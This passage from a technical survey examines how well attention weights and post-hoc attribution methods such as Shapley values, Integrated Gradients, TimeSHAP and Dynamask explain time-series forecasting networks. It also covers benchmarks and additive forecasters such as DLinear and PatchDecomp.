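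### Forecasters with little use for attention

Several transformer forecasters would fail the test with equal weights. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones in two of them, PatchTST and iTransformer. PatchTST applies attention to segments of a series, and iTransformer applies it to whole series. The error stayed about the same on most datasets and sometimes fell. Removing attention altogether also did little harm, though accuracy fell slightly on electricity and traffic data. Disturbing the attention weights of trained networks had little effect, whereas similar disturbances to the other layers greatly increased the error.

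*Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025) compared models with and without attention on 28 forecasting tasks. Attention was significantly better on one task and significantly worse on six. The weights in such a network can look orderly on a chart and still have almost no effect on the forecast. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, however, did worse without its computed attention weights.

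Weights that respond to the input can also be misread. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, forecast Panama's electricity load for the next 24 hours with a network that weights the weather and calendar data for each of those hours. Taking the hour with the highest weight as the hour of peak demand would have been wrong on all 31 days tested, with a median error of 5 hours, whereas the forecast's own peak had a median error of 0 hours. With two other random seeds, the highest-weighted hour had median errors of 6 hours and 1 hour.

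The weights were not arbitrary, because they became almost equal when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with averages. But the network uses one set of weights to produce all 24 values, so its design does not tie the highest weight to the highest load. The experiment also does not show how much the weights affect the forecast.

### Masking the weights in CVTA

Serrano and Smith's deletion test reached medical time series with Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*. The name stands for Cross-Variable Temporal Attention, a network that predicts the next reading of each variable in irregular records. It keeps only the last reading of each variable, the time since that reading and the most recent slope. One attention layer weights the variables' last readings, another weights their slopes, and each layer produces a correction:

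forecast = last reading + correction from readings + correction from slopes.

On intensive-care records with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three highest weights for each prediction to zero and rescaled the others. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, from about 0.002. When they did the same with the three lowest weights, the error changed by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

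The first result shows that the high weights matter to the model. The second is almost guaranteed, because if the three lowest weights add up to 0.001, deleting them raises the others by only a tenth of a per cent. A harder test would have deleted three variables at random, or the top three in a gradient ranking. Attention did poorly on text when compared with gradient rankings. Some of the rise in error, which was about 130-fold for oxygen saturation, may also come from putting the network in a state that never occurred in training.

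CVTA has an advantage over recurrent networks because each vector it weights comes from a single variable. Deleting a variable's weight in both layers removes that variable's influence on the forecasts of all other variables, so asking how much a weight matters is nearly the same as asking how much its input variable matters.

Attention weights don't reflect the influence of a variable's own last reading, which enters the forecast without passing through attention. In one case, a patient's lactate was last measured at 16.96, and the network predicted 21.33. Bicarbonate had the highest attention weight (0.22), ahead of lactate (0.17). But the two corrections contributed only 4.37 of the forecast. The remaining 16.96 was the last lactate reading, which would stay in the forecast even if lactate's attention weight were deleted.

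Joshi and Hauskrecht explain the high weights in this case by the physiology of a patient with dangerously high lactate. But in their equations, the weights depend only on which variable the network is predicting, which variables have been measured and how long ago. A patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would get the same weights, so the list of variables may be medically sensible, but it cannot be a response to this patient's high lactate. One benefit of this design is that a new value cannot affect the forecast by changing the weights, as it can in RETAIN.

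### Replacing the inputs

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) test the inputs directly. They explain the forecasts of MOMENT, a large pretrained network, by ranking the last 128 time steps. They then replace the highest-ranked steps with the dataset average and run the network again. Each of the 72 forecast steps passes if this changes the forecast by at least a minimum amount and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked steps does.

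The comparison includes integrated gradients and TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for sequences. Li and colleagues' method, semantic flow, scores time steps by how much the network's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. The table shows the percentage of forecast steps that passed.

| Dataset | Random order | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
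| ETTh1 (industrial data) | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Ranking time steps by attention did worse than ranking them randomly on two datasets, and beat integrated gradients only on the weather data. A second measure subtracts the effect of replacing the lowest-ranked steps from the effect of replacing the highest-ranked ones. This difference was negative for attention on three of the four datasets. On ETTh1, replacing the steps with the least attention changed the forecast by 0.316, while replacing those with the most changed it by 0.229. The difference was positive on all four datasets for integrated gradients and TimeSHAP.

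MOMENT's attention is therefore a poor guide to which time steps its forecasts depend on. Li and colleagues never changed the attention weights, so the weights may still matter a great deal inside the network. A transformer also has many attention layers and heads, and a single score per time step depends on how these are combined. Li and colleagues describe their scores only as normalised attention weights.

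MOMENT's attention was not designed to explain predictions, so its failure is weak evidence against networks designed for that purpose. Meng and colleagues' test of IMV-LSTM is more relevant to such networks. In that test, several post-hoc methods beat the built-in scores.

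## Explaining a standard time-series network after training

In the tests on IMV-LSTM and MOMENT, several post-hoc methods ranked the inputs better than attention weights did. These methods treat the trained network as a function f, change its input or differentiate its output, and turn the results into importance scores. They differ in which changes they make and how they divide credit for the output among the inputs.

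### Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

All three methods compare the input x with a baseline b, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as zeros or the averages of the training data. The formula for occlusion is:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).

The introduction's toy model with a product shows the weakness of changing one input at a time. The model is y = 2AB + C, where A is variable 1 at step 3, B is variable 2 at step 3 and C is variable 2 at step 1. With all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the occlusion scores for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 1. These add up to 5, although the output is 3, because A and B each receive full credit for their product. Redundant inputs cause the opposite error, since neither gets credit if the other can replace it.

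Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start from the baseline, restore the inputs one by one in some order, and credit each input with the change it causes. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
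| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the original toy model, y = 2A + C, the order makes no difference. The general formula groups together all orders in which the same set S of inputs comes before input i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. Hertel and colleagues list four properties, and only this formula has all four. The scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable inputs get the same score, an input that never changes anything scores 0, and an input's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

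The full calculation takes too much computation. The Beijing forecaster's 80 inputs form about 10²⁴ subsets, so programs sample a small number of orders or subsets instead.

Integrated Gradients is much cheaper. A plain gradient describes only very small changes, which can be misleading when a network is confident. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of 10A. At A = 1 the probability is 0.99995 and the gradient only 0.0005, although A is responsible for the whole prediction. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

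IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, A now scores about 0.5, the full rise in probability from 0.5 to nearly 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. For y = 2AB + C, A, B and C each score 1, the same as their Shapley values. The two methods disagree for y = A²B. Integrated Gradients gives A 2/3 and B 1/3 because the output is more sensitive to A along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each because they depend only on whether an input is present or absent.

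### TimeSHAP: variables, events and cells

KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values, takes a single set of inputs. If it is applied to the latest event a recurrent network has read and the hidden state is left unchanged, it assigns all the credit to that event. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces parts of the whole sequence with training averages. It computes one set of Shapley values for variables, by replacing a variable at every step, another for events, by replacing all variables at one step, and a third for single cells, each of which is one variable at one step.

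TimeSHAP was developed for a network that detects bank account takeovers. The median sequence in the test had about 139 events, so 32,000 sampled subsets were a negligible fraction of the possible ones. To reduce the number of possible subsets, TimeSHAP finds a point before which all events together contribute almost nothing, and merges those events into one. With the chosen tolerance, the median length fell to 14. The relative standard deviation of the scores over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so a score's standard deviation was still typically about as large as its average.

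Merging old events can hide important ones, because TimeSHAP tests only their combined contribution. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the total is 0 and TimeSHAP merges both. TimeSHAP also computes individual cell scores only where an important variable meets an important event, so a variable whose effects cancel over time gets none.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the fraud score. In one case, however, it contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and several transactions followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise, but this agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible. The explanation also gave the client's age a surprisingly large role, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients. This is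 better evidence for the explanation because Bento and colleagues could check the false alarms separately, although other variables that vary with age could also have caused them.

### FIT and Dynamask: new information and optimised masks

FIT, the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, scores an observation by how much it contributes to a change in the prediction at the moment it arrives. It measures changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart:

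importance = KL(new prediction, old prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction given only this observation).

Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when a new set of readings arrives. The first term is 0.83. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.7, the second term is 0.03 and blood pressure scores 0.81. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk only to 0.3, heart rate scores 0.30. Estimating the risk from one new reading alone requires a second model that generates plausible values for the other readings.

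A reading that leaves the risk at 0.8 cannot score above 0, even if it is the reason the risk stays high. FIT is therefore better suited to finding what triggered an alarm than to finding everything a prediction depends on.

Dynamask, from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, searches for a mask, a table with a number m between 0 and 1 for every cell. It replaces each reading by

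m · (reading) + (1 − m) · (average of nearby readings)

and adjusts the mask by gradient descent until the network's output stays close to the original while only a chosen share of the cells keep their real values. A second penalty discourages the mask from jumping between neighbouring time steps. The search starts afresh for every prediction. Because it rewards a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the output, it may keep only one of two sensors that carry the same signal.

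### A benchmark with known answers

Experiments are needed to show which of these methods works best on real networks. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* tested ten post-hoc methods on synthetic data in which the researchers knew which cells (values of one variable at one time step) were informative. Each example had 50 variables and 50 time steps, and its 2,500 cells were filled with noise or artificial series. In most datasets, the researchers added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block revealed the class. They varied the block's size and position and used seven processes to generate the background, which produced 70 datasets.

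They trained two kinds of LSTM, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent, since a network that had not learned the task might not use the right cells. They replaced deleted cells with values drawn from the process that had generated the background, so the altered inputs still looked like ordinary data.

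Precision was the share of the selected cells' total importance that belonged to informative cells. Recall was the share of the informative cells' total importance that the selection covered. The researchers calculated both at several cut-offs and reported the area under each curve.

No method was consistently better than the others, and the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. For LSTMs, deleting the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as deleting cells in a random order. The methods generally found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps, including those that were pure noise.

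The researchers gave the same data to an ordinary image network, which treats the table as a picture, and rearranged it into one long series for a TCN. The maps became much clearer in both cases, which the researchers took as evidence that the methods confuse time steps with variables. They did not establish the mathematical cause, and warned against treating time series as images in practice because predictions often get worse.

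Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any method that produces a table of scores R:

1. Mask one time step and recompute the whole table. The step's time score is the total absolute change in R.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time and compute a variable score in the same way.
3. Multiply the two scores to get the importance of the cell. Cells at all other steps score 0.

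The table shows results for the TCN on two datasets, one where the block stays in a fixed position and one where it moves. SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values.

| Method | Precision, fixed block | Recall, fixed block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
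| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling improved every figure, but the results remained poor. More than 35 per cent of the cells in these datasets are informative, so picking cells at random would give a precision above 0.35. The precision of 0.381 is an area under a curve, so it is not exactly comparable to that baseline, but it is far from reliable.

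Rescaling also distorts the scores. In the original toy model, Integrated Gradients gives variable 1 a score of 2 at step 3 and variable 2 a score of 1 at step 1. Rescaling squares these to 4 and 1. If the scores come from plain gradients, rescaling turns them all into 0, because a linear model's gradient is the same for every input and masking doesn't change it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 50 variables, one explanation needs 300 extra tables if five steps pass the threshold, and 2,550 if all do. A version that scores each variable once over the whole series needs only 100, but it brings back the problem of multiplying totals. In the toy model, it gives a score of 2 to variable 1 at step 1, which the model ignores, and a score of only 1 to variable 2 at step 1, which the model uses.

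### TIMING and the problem of opposite effects

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, attribute some of the apparent failures to the tests used to evaluate explanations. If one reading raises a predicted probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, deleting both at once leaves the probability unchanged, so an explanation that correctly ranks them first gets no credit. Jang and colleagues instead use cumulative prediction difference, which deletes the readings one at a time and adds up the absolute changes, giving 0.6 in this example.

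They compared 14 methods, including their own, on predictions of death in intensive care. The table shows some of the results, with comprehensiveness multiplied by 100. Extrmask is a successor to Dynamask that also learns the replacement values.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, top 20% deleted together | Cumulative difference, top 50 deleted in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 1.63 | 0.052 |
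| TIMING | 0.44 | 0.366 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| FIT | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | −0.26 | 0.016 |

Integrated Gradients appears useless by the first measure but nearly the best by the second. According to Jang and colleagues, masking methods such as Extrmask tend to give no importance to readings that lower the prediction, so the readings they select all move the prediction in the same direction and their effects add up.

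Jang and colleagues point out that a ranking that alternates between readings with positive and negative effects can inflate the cumulative measure. They therefore rank by absolute size, ignoring the signs.

TIMING modifies Integrated Gradients. The usual straight path shrinks all readings together, which preserves the pattern over time and may produce inputs unlike any in the training data. TIMING shrinks only randomly chosen segments, keeps the other readings at their real values, and averages the results over many such choices. In the term 2AB, A scores 1 when both inputs shrink together and 2 when only A shrinks. If the two cases are equally common, A and B each score 1.5 on average, so their scores total 3 even though the term is worth 2. Jang and colleagues prove that TIMING does not satisfy completeness.

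TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients on the intensive-care data is about as large as the standard error of either score (0.021). The lead is much larger on data from industrial boilers, where TIMING scores 1.58 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.75. TIMING takes about 0.04 seconds per patient.

The same experiments raise doubts about FIT, which had come first by a wide margin in its designers' simulations. On a later version of one of these simulations that defined the correct cells differently, FIT's precision was 0.522, compared with 0.902 for occlusion and 0.918 for Integrated Gradients. Dynamask had a precision of 0.362 and a recall of 0.754, so it found many of the correct cells but also selected many incorrect ones.

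### Groups or single cells

Shapley methods also depend on the choice of players, each a set of inputs that a program switches on and off together. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses blocks of related variables over a stretch of time as players. It groups variables by statistical dependence in the training data, then divides each group's series wherever its distribution changes. For electrical transformer data with seven variables and 128 time steps, this reduced 896 cells to about 24 players.

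In deletion tests on four datasets, GroupSegment-SHAP beat five other Shapley methods. On the transformer data, the area under the curve of rising error was 26.5, against 24.4 for the runner-up and 14.9 for TimeSHAP. In a separate run, removing the grouping reduced the area from 25.9 to 18.2. With 50 sampled orders, GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.47 seconds per explanation, compared with 2.0 for TimeSHAP. On synthetic data, it best recovered the planted patterns, with an average overlap of 0.403 against 0.324 for the next method. But Kim and Park planted blocks of variables over time segments, and they acknowledge that this may favour their method.

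Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, make the opposite choice and treat every cell as a player. They also change what the players earn. The payoff of a set S of inputs is the negative squared error of the forecast made from S:

v(S) = −(actual value − forecast from S)².

A cell's score therefore measures how much it improved the forecast, and one can compute it only after the outcome is known. In the original toy model, the forecast is 3. The two active inputs score 6 and 3 if the actual value is also 3, but −2 and −1 if it is 1, even though the forecast depends on them in the same way in both cases.

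To reduce computation, TempShap samples random orders of the cells and runs each order both forwards and backwards. Zhao and colleagues prove that one such pair gives the exact values for any linear forecaster, and they confirmed this in experiments on three real datasets. Nonlinear networks needed more pairs.

Their synthetic test favoured explanations at the level of single cells (one variable at one time step). The target depended on one variable around step 9 and another around step 17. On average, TempShap placed them at steps 9.4 and 16.4, and GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5. The data contained blocks of correlated variables, so a method that groups such variables could not separate the one that mattered from the rest of its block. TempShap took 0.5 seconds and GroupSegment-SHAP took 64.2 seconds, most of which went on forming the groups. Kim and Park estimate the variable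 groups once and reuse them for every explanation, which may partly explain why their own timings differ.

Zhao and colleagues also tested redundancy, using two variables that were nearly identical copies of the signal behind the target. Deleting one cell at a time credited the pair with 50 per cent of its joint value, because the remaining copy still supplied the signal. TempShap credited the pair with 104 per cent, with a spread of 8 points between runs.

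### Inputs the network has never seen

Like deletion tests, occlusion and Shapley methods run the network on altered inputs, so the output may change only because the input is strange.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, measured the effect on images of handwritten digits, where the black background is known to be uninformative. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black, with the average grey, and with grey followed by retraining the network. Neither grey version reproduced the fall in accuracy seen with black.

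Time series rarely have an equivalent of an image's black background, so researchers have tried to make the replacements more realistic. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for whole segments and replaces a missing segment with a straight line between its end points, which avoids sudden jumps. However, the line may still carry information that affects the network's output. In a heart recording, for example, a flat stretch in place of a beat could look like a missed beat.

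Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, train a separate network to break a series down into a few learned patterns and rebuild it. They then change one pattern and generate a complete new series, which should stay close to the original data. They prove that this method ranks the effects of different changes correctly if the explained network's outputs on the generated series are close enough to its outputs on the true altered series, but this condition is hard to meet.

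Replacing deleted values more realistically can reverse the result of a comparison between explanation methods. Zhao and colleagues ran 27 deletion tests, covering three datasets, three kinds of network and three training runs of each. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, TempShap's ranking beat single-cell deletion in 26 tests and PAX-TS, a method based on small local changes, in 24. When they estimated each deleted value from the remaining ones, TempShap beat single-cell deletion in only 11 tests and PAX-TS in only 3. The estimates were poor for some deletions in one dataset, but leaving that dataset out did not restore TempShap's advantage over single-cell deletion.

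The two kinds of replacement also measure different things. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the network uses only the first. Replacing the first sensor's reading with its average changes the forecast, which correctly shows that the network uses that sensor. Replacing it with an estimate from the second sensor leaves the forecast unchanged, because the estimate equals the original value. Realistic replacement therefore measures whether an input adds information that the others lack. This is useful for deciding which sensors to install, but not for finding out which ones a network uses.

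### Maps that survive random weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when its learned weights are replaced. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same saliency maps as before, so those maps mostly reflected the image and the architecture.

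Methods that multiply by the input can look better than they are. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each reading's average gradient by the reading's difference from its baseline. If a standardised series has one spike of 10 and other readings near 1, the spike will probably get the highest score even from a network with random weights. A chart of the scores then resembles the series, and a user may conclude from this that the network learned to detect the spike. Comparing the trained network's scores with those of a randomised copy would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

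Passing the check is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a method that assigned random scores would pass too. A faithful method can also fail. A recurrent network with random weights may retain little information from old readings, so a faithful explanation would emphasise the last few steps, as it might for the trained network. The 2020 benchmark and the TempShap experiments did not include this check, although both papers cite it.

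### Training a network to be easier to explain

Ismail and colleagues change the training of the network instead of the explanation method. At each step of saliency-guided training, they find the inputs with the smallest gradients, replace them with random values from the normal range, and run the network again. The loss then has two parts:

loss = prediction error + λ · KL(output on original input, output on masked input).

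The second part penalises the network if changing low-gradient inputs changes its output. The network learns to ignore these inputs, and their gradients move closer to zero. Ismail and colleagues report that several gradient methods had higher precision and recall in time-series classification, and that recurrent networks lost less of the importance of early time steps. Accuracy stayed about the same.

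The procedure needs twice the memory of ordinary training and takes longer. On a standard image task, it took 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes at 24 seconds, or about two and a half hours instead of 47 minutes. It may also reinforce early mistakes. If a useful variable has a small gradient at the start, the procedure replaces it with noise, which can lead the network to keep ignoring it. The explanations would then accurately describe a network that fails to use a useful variable.

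Hertel and colleagues mask inputs during training so that they can compute Shapley values exactly. Their model, SHAPformer, is a transformer that forecasts electricity loads. In training, each past day's load and each other variable has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. The network hides an input by setting its attention weight to zero, so it needs no replacement value. Because the network has learned to forecast from incomplete data, they can run it on all 8,192 subsets of its 13 input groups.

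On the German load data, SHAPformer produced an explanation in 0.6 seconds, compared with eight minutes for conventional SHAP. Its forecast error was only about 1 per cent higher than a standard transformer's, but training took more than ten times as long. Each additional group doubles the number of subsets, so exact values soon become impractical to compute if a user wants scores for single hours. On the artificial loads, SHAPformer's scores came closest to the known correct values, although they understated the effect of the month.

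Both training procedures produce explanations of the network they train, which may work differently from the standard network it replaces. On the German data, SHAPformer relied most on the previous week's load. Conventional Shapley scores for the standard transformer put the hour and the day of the week first and gave past load much less importance. Hertel and colleagues consider both ways of forecasting reasonable, because either the calendar or recent loads can reveal the usual daily pattern. They trust SHAPformer's ranking more as a description of the data, but a grid operator that already uses the standard transformer could not rely on that ranking to explain the standard transformer's forecasts.

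## Forecasts computed as sums of contributions

Several forecasters, like RETAIN, report contributions that add up to the output, rather than reporting attention weights. These forecasters differ in what a contribution depends on, and therefore in what a user can conclude from it.

### DLinear: one coefficient per reading

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DLinear, the simplest of these designs, as a baseline for long-range forecasts. DLinear takes a 25-step moving average of a series as its trend, then subtracts the trend from the series to get a remainder. One linear layer forecasts from the trend and another from the remainder, and the final forecast is the sum of the two.

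As *EMForecaster* (2025) points out, the moving average is linear too, so the whole network is one linear map. Apart from a constant, each forecast is

ŷ = Σₜ cₜ xₜ,

and the reading at step t contributes cₜxₜ. If yesterday's load was 50 and its coefficient is 0.6, it contributes 30.

Zeng and colleagues plot the weights of the two layers. For hourly road traffic, the chart shows daily and weekly cycles, because the latest reading has a high weight in forecasts for whole days ahead and a higher one in forecasts for whole weeks ahead. These weights differ from the coefficients cₜ. Each reading affects the trend at up to 25 steps, so its coefficient combines weights from both layers at several positions.

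The coefficients are also not unique. Neighbouring readings are often almost equal, so many sets of coefficients forecast about equally well. The starting values help determine which set training arrives at, and Zeng and colleagues started with equal weights instead of random ones to get smooth charts. The contributions are exact for the trained network, but an equally accurate DLinear could assign different contributions to the same readings.

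DLinear forecasts each series only from its own past and uses the same coefficients for all of them, so it provides no measure of variable importance. The coefficients also stay the same from one window to the next, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such a model has difficulty with sudden changes in a series' behaviour.

In most comparisons in their experiments, the linear models' errors were 20 to 50 per cent lower than those of the best transformer. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, DLinear's mean squared error was 0.140 and the transformer's was 0.193. The linear models read 336 past steps and the transformers 96, because longer windows tended to make the transformers overfit. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes an ongoing debate. Newer transformers have improved, and practitioners see advantages in using them when other variables matter. DLinear's explanation is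 also least useful in that situation.

### Three separate properties

DLinear's contributions add up to the forecast, and each depends on only one reading. But they are not concentrated on a few readings, since a window of 336 steps produces 336 contributions. If a model's contributions add up to the forecast, they can each depend on only one reading without being concentrated on a few readings, or be concentrated without each depending on only one.

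Four simple methods can forecast the next reading after 2, 4, 6 and 8. One of them, the weighted average, gives each reading a weight proportional to its size.

| Forecast | Contributions | Sum | Contributions if the first reading is 12 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 | 3, 1, 1.5, 2 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average | 0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 3.2 | 6 | 4.8, 0.53, 1.2, 2.13 | 8.67 |
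| Largest reading | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Last reading | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 |

All four sets of contributions sum to the forecast. In the plain average, changing the first reading doesn't change the other contributions, but all four readings contribute. When the forecast is the largest reading, only one reading contributes, but whether the 8 contributes depends on the other three. Only the last-reading forecast has all three properties. The weighted average has only the first, since its contributions sum to the forecast but all four readings contribute, and the last reading's contribution falls from 3.2 to 2.13 although that reading is still 8.

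If each contribution depends on only one input, it also shows how much the forecast would change if that input were set to zero. Setting the 8 to zero lowers the plain average by 2, which is the 8's contribution. The weighted average falls by only 1.33, from 6 to 4.67, although the 8 contributed 3.2. The difference arises because setting the 8 to zero also changes the weights of the other inputs.

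A post-hoc method can split any network's forecast into contributions that add up to it exactly. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) starts from a blank input, reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. The forecast for the blank input plus these changes always equals the final forecast. But if inputs interact, each group's credit depends on the chosen order. Shapley values avoid this dependence by averaging over all orders.

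Kechyn applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales. In a test on 30 of them, deleting readings in order of importance changed the forecast faster than deleting them at random. However, the results varied with the random sample that a SHAP estimator used, so the test seems to have assessed SHAP scores for single readings rather than the group contributions.

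### PatchDecomp: one contribution per stretch of time

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) presents a network that can use several variables and still divide its forecast among the inputs. The network splits its inputs into patches, which are stretches of one variable, such as a day of hourly readings. In the main example, it forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity prices from a week of prices and five variables known in advance, including expected load and generation. With 24-hour patches, these inputs make 47 patches.

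1. **Standardisation.** For each variable, the network subtracts the mean of the window and divides by its standard deviation.
2. **Encoding.** It cuts each series into patches, and a small network turns every patch into a vector zᵢ. This vector also includes the patch's position in time and any static information, but no readings from other patches.
3. **Attention.** A single attention layer gives each patch a weight αᵢ for the period to be forecast and adds up the weighted vectors.
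4. **Second sum.** The network adds all the vectors again, this time multiplied by learned weights uᵢ that are the same for every forecast.
5. **Output.** A linear layer W turns the result into 24 hourly values. The network multiplies them by the standard deviation of past prices and adds the mean.

After the encoding, the network only takes weighted sums and applies linear layers, so it can keep the patches apart until the end. With a single attention head, whose matrix V transforms the vectors, the contribution of patch i before the final rescaling is

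W(αᵢ V zᵢ + uᵢ ⊙ zᵢ).

Each contribution is a curve of 24 values, one for each forecast hour. A user can therefore see, for example, that yesterday's prices raised the forecast for the morning but not for the evening, which a single importance score can't show.

The contribution still depends on other patches in two ways. First, the softmax divides each patch's exponentiated attention score by the total for all patches. If a patch has an exponentiated score of 1 and the others total 3, its weight is 0.25. If a change in another patch raises the others' total to 4, the weight falls to 0.2, and the attention part of the contribution shrinks by a fifth. Second, the network standardises prices using the mean and standard deviation of the whole window, so a price spike on Monday changes the standardised prices for all the other days. The mean that the network adds back at the end also depends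 on all past prices.

PatchDecomp is nevertheless easier to interpret than the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), whose LSTM mixes time steps before attention assigns them weights. In PatchDecomp, each weighted vector contains information from only one patch, apart from the standardisation.

Among six networks forecasting electricity prices, PatchDecomp had the lowest squared error in two of five markets, and TFT had the lowest in the other three. On seven standard benchmarks without additional variables, PatchDecomp ranked in the leading group by squared error. It did well on hourly data from electrical transformers, which Tomioka and Yoshimura attribute to cycles that fit within a patch. On one of the two datasets with 15-minute readings, its error was 0.57 for forecasts 192 steps ahead, compared with 0.33 for DLinear. The longest patch they tried, 48 steps, covers only half a day at that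 interval.

Tomioka and Yoshimura replaced the highest-ranked 5 to 15 per cent of inputs with averages and measured how much the forecast changed. In all five electricity markets, it changed more than when they deleted random patches. It also changed more than TFT's forecast did when they deleted the inputs ranked highest by TFT's combined variable and attention weights.

The comparison with random patches is sound, but it is an easy test. The comparison with TFT involves two different networks, so PatchDecomp's forecast may have changed more because it relies on fewer inputs. PatchDecomp does concentrate its contributions, mainly on the last day's prices and the next day's expected load and generation. It picked out roughly the same patches in five training runs, while TFT's importance scores varied considerably in some markets. PatchDecomp's training loss does not reward this concentration,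 so the contributions could be more evenly spread on another dataset.

Zheng and colleagues overlook this test when they write that designs such as DLinear and PatchDecomp were never evaluated as faithful explanations. However, the test did not include a post-hoc ranking of PatchDecomp's own inputs.

### Additive networks and interactions

An additive network replaces DLinear's coefficients with curves. Each input passes through its own small network, and the forecast is the sum of the outputs:

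ŷ = β + Σₖ fₖ(xₖ).

A curve can represent, for example, a load that rises in both cold and hot weather. Because fₖ takes a single number as input, one can plot it completely, and the plot shows its contribution to every forecast. *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) was an early use of such networks for multivariate series.

Jo and Kim (2022), in *Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting*, gave each variable a separate small network at every time step. With seven variables and eight steps, this gives 56 curves for each series forecast. To test the contributions, they trained the network 1,000 times on artificial data with five wave-shaped series and three series of noise. The noise series made no noticeable contribution, and only related series contributed to each forecast. On hourly data from one electrical transformer, the network explained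 74.7 per cent of the variation one step ahead, compared with 77.0 per cent for the best standard network and 70.1 per cent for an LSTM.

Additive networks lose accuracy when inputs interact. Suppose the target is 2AB, where A and B are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best additive forecast is A + B − 0.5. It gives 1.5 when both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. When the target is 0, it gives 0.5 if one input is 1 and −0.5 if both are 0. The forecast is off by 0.5 in every case, and more data will not reduce the error. In a time series, the interacting inputs may also be two readings of the same variable, as when a high temperature matters only if it lasts.

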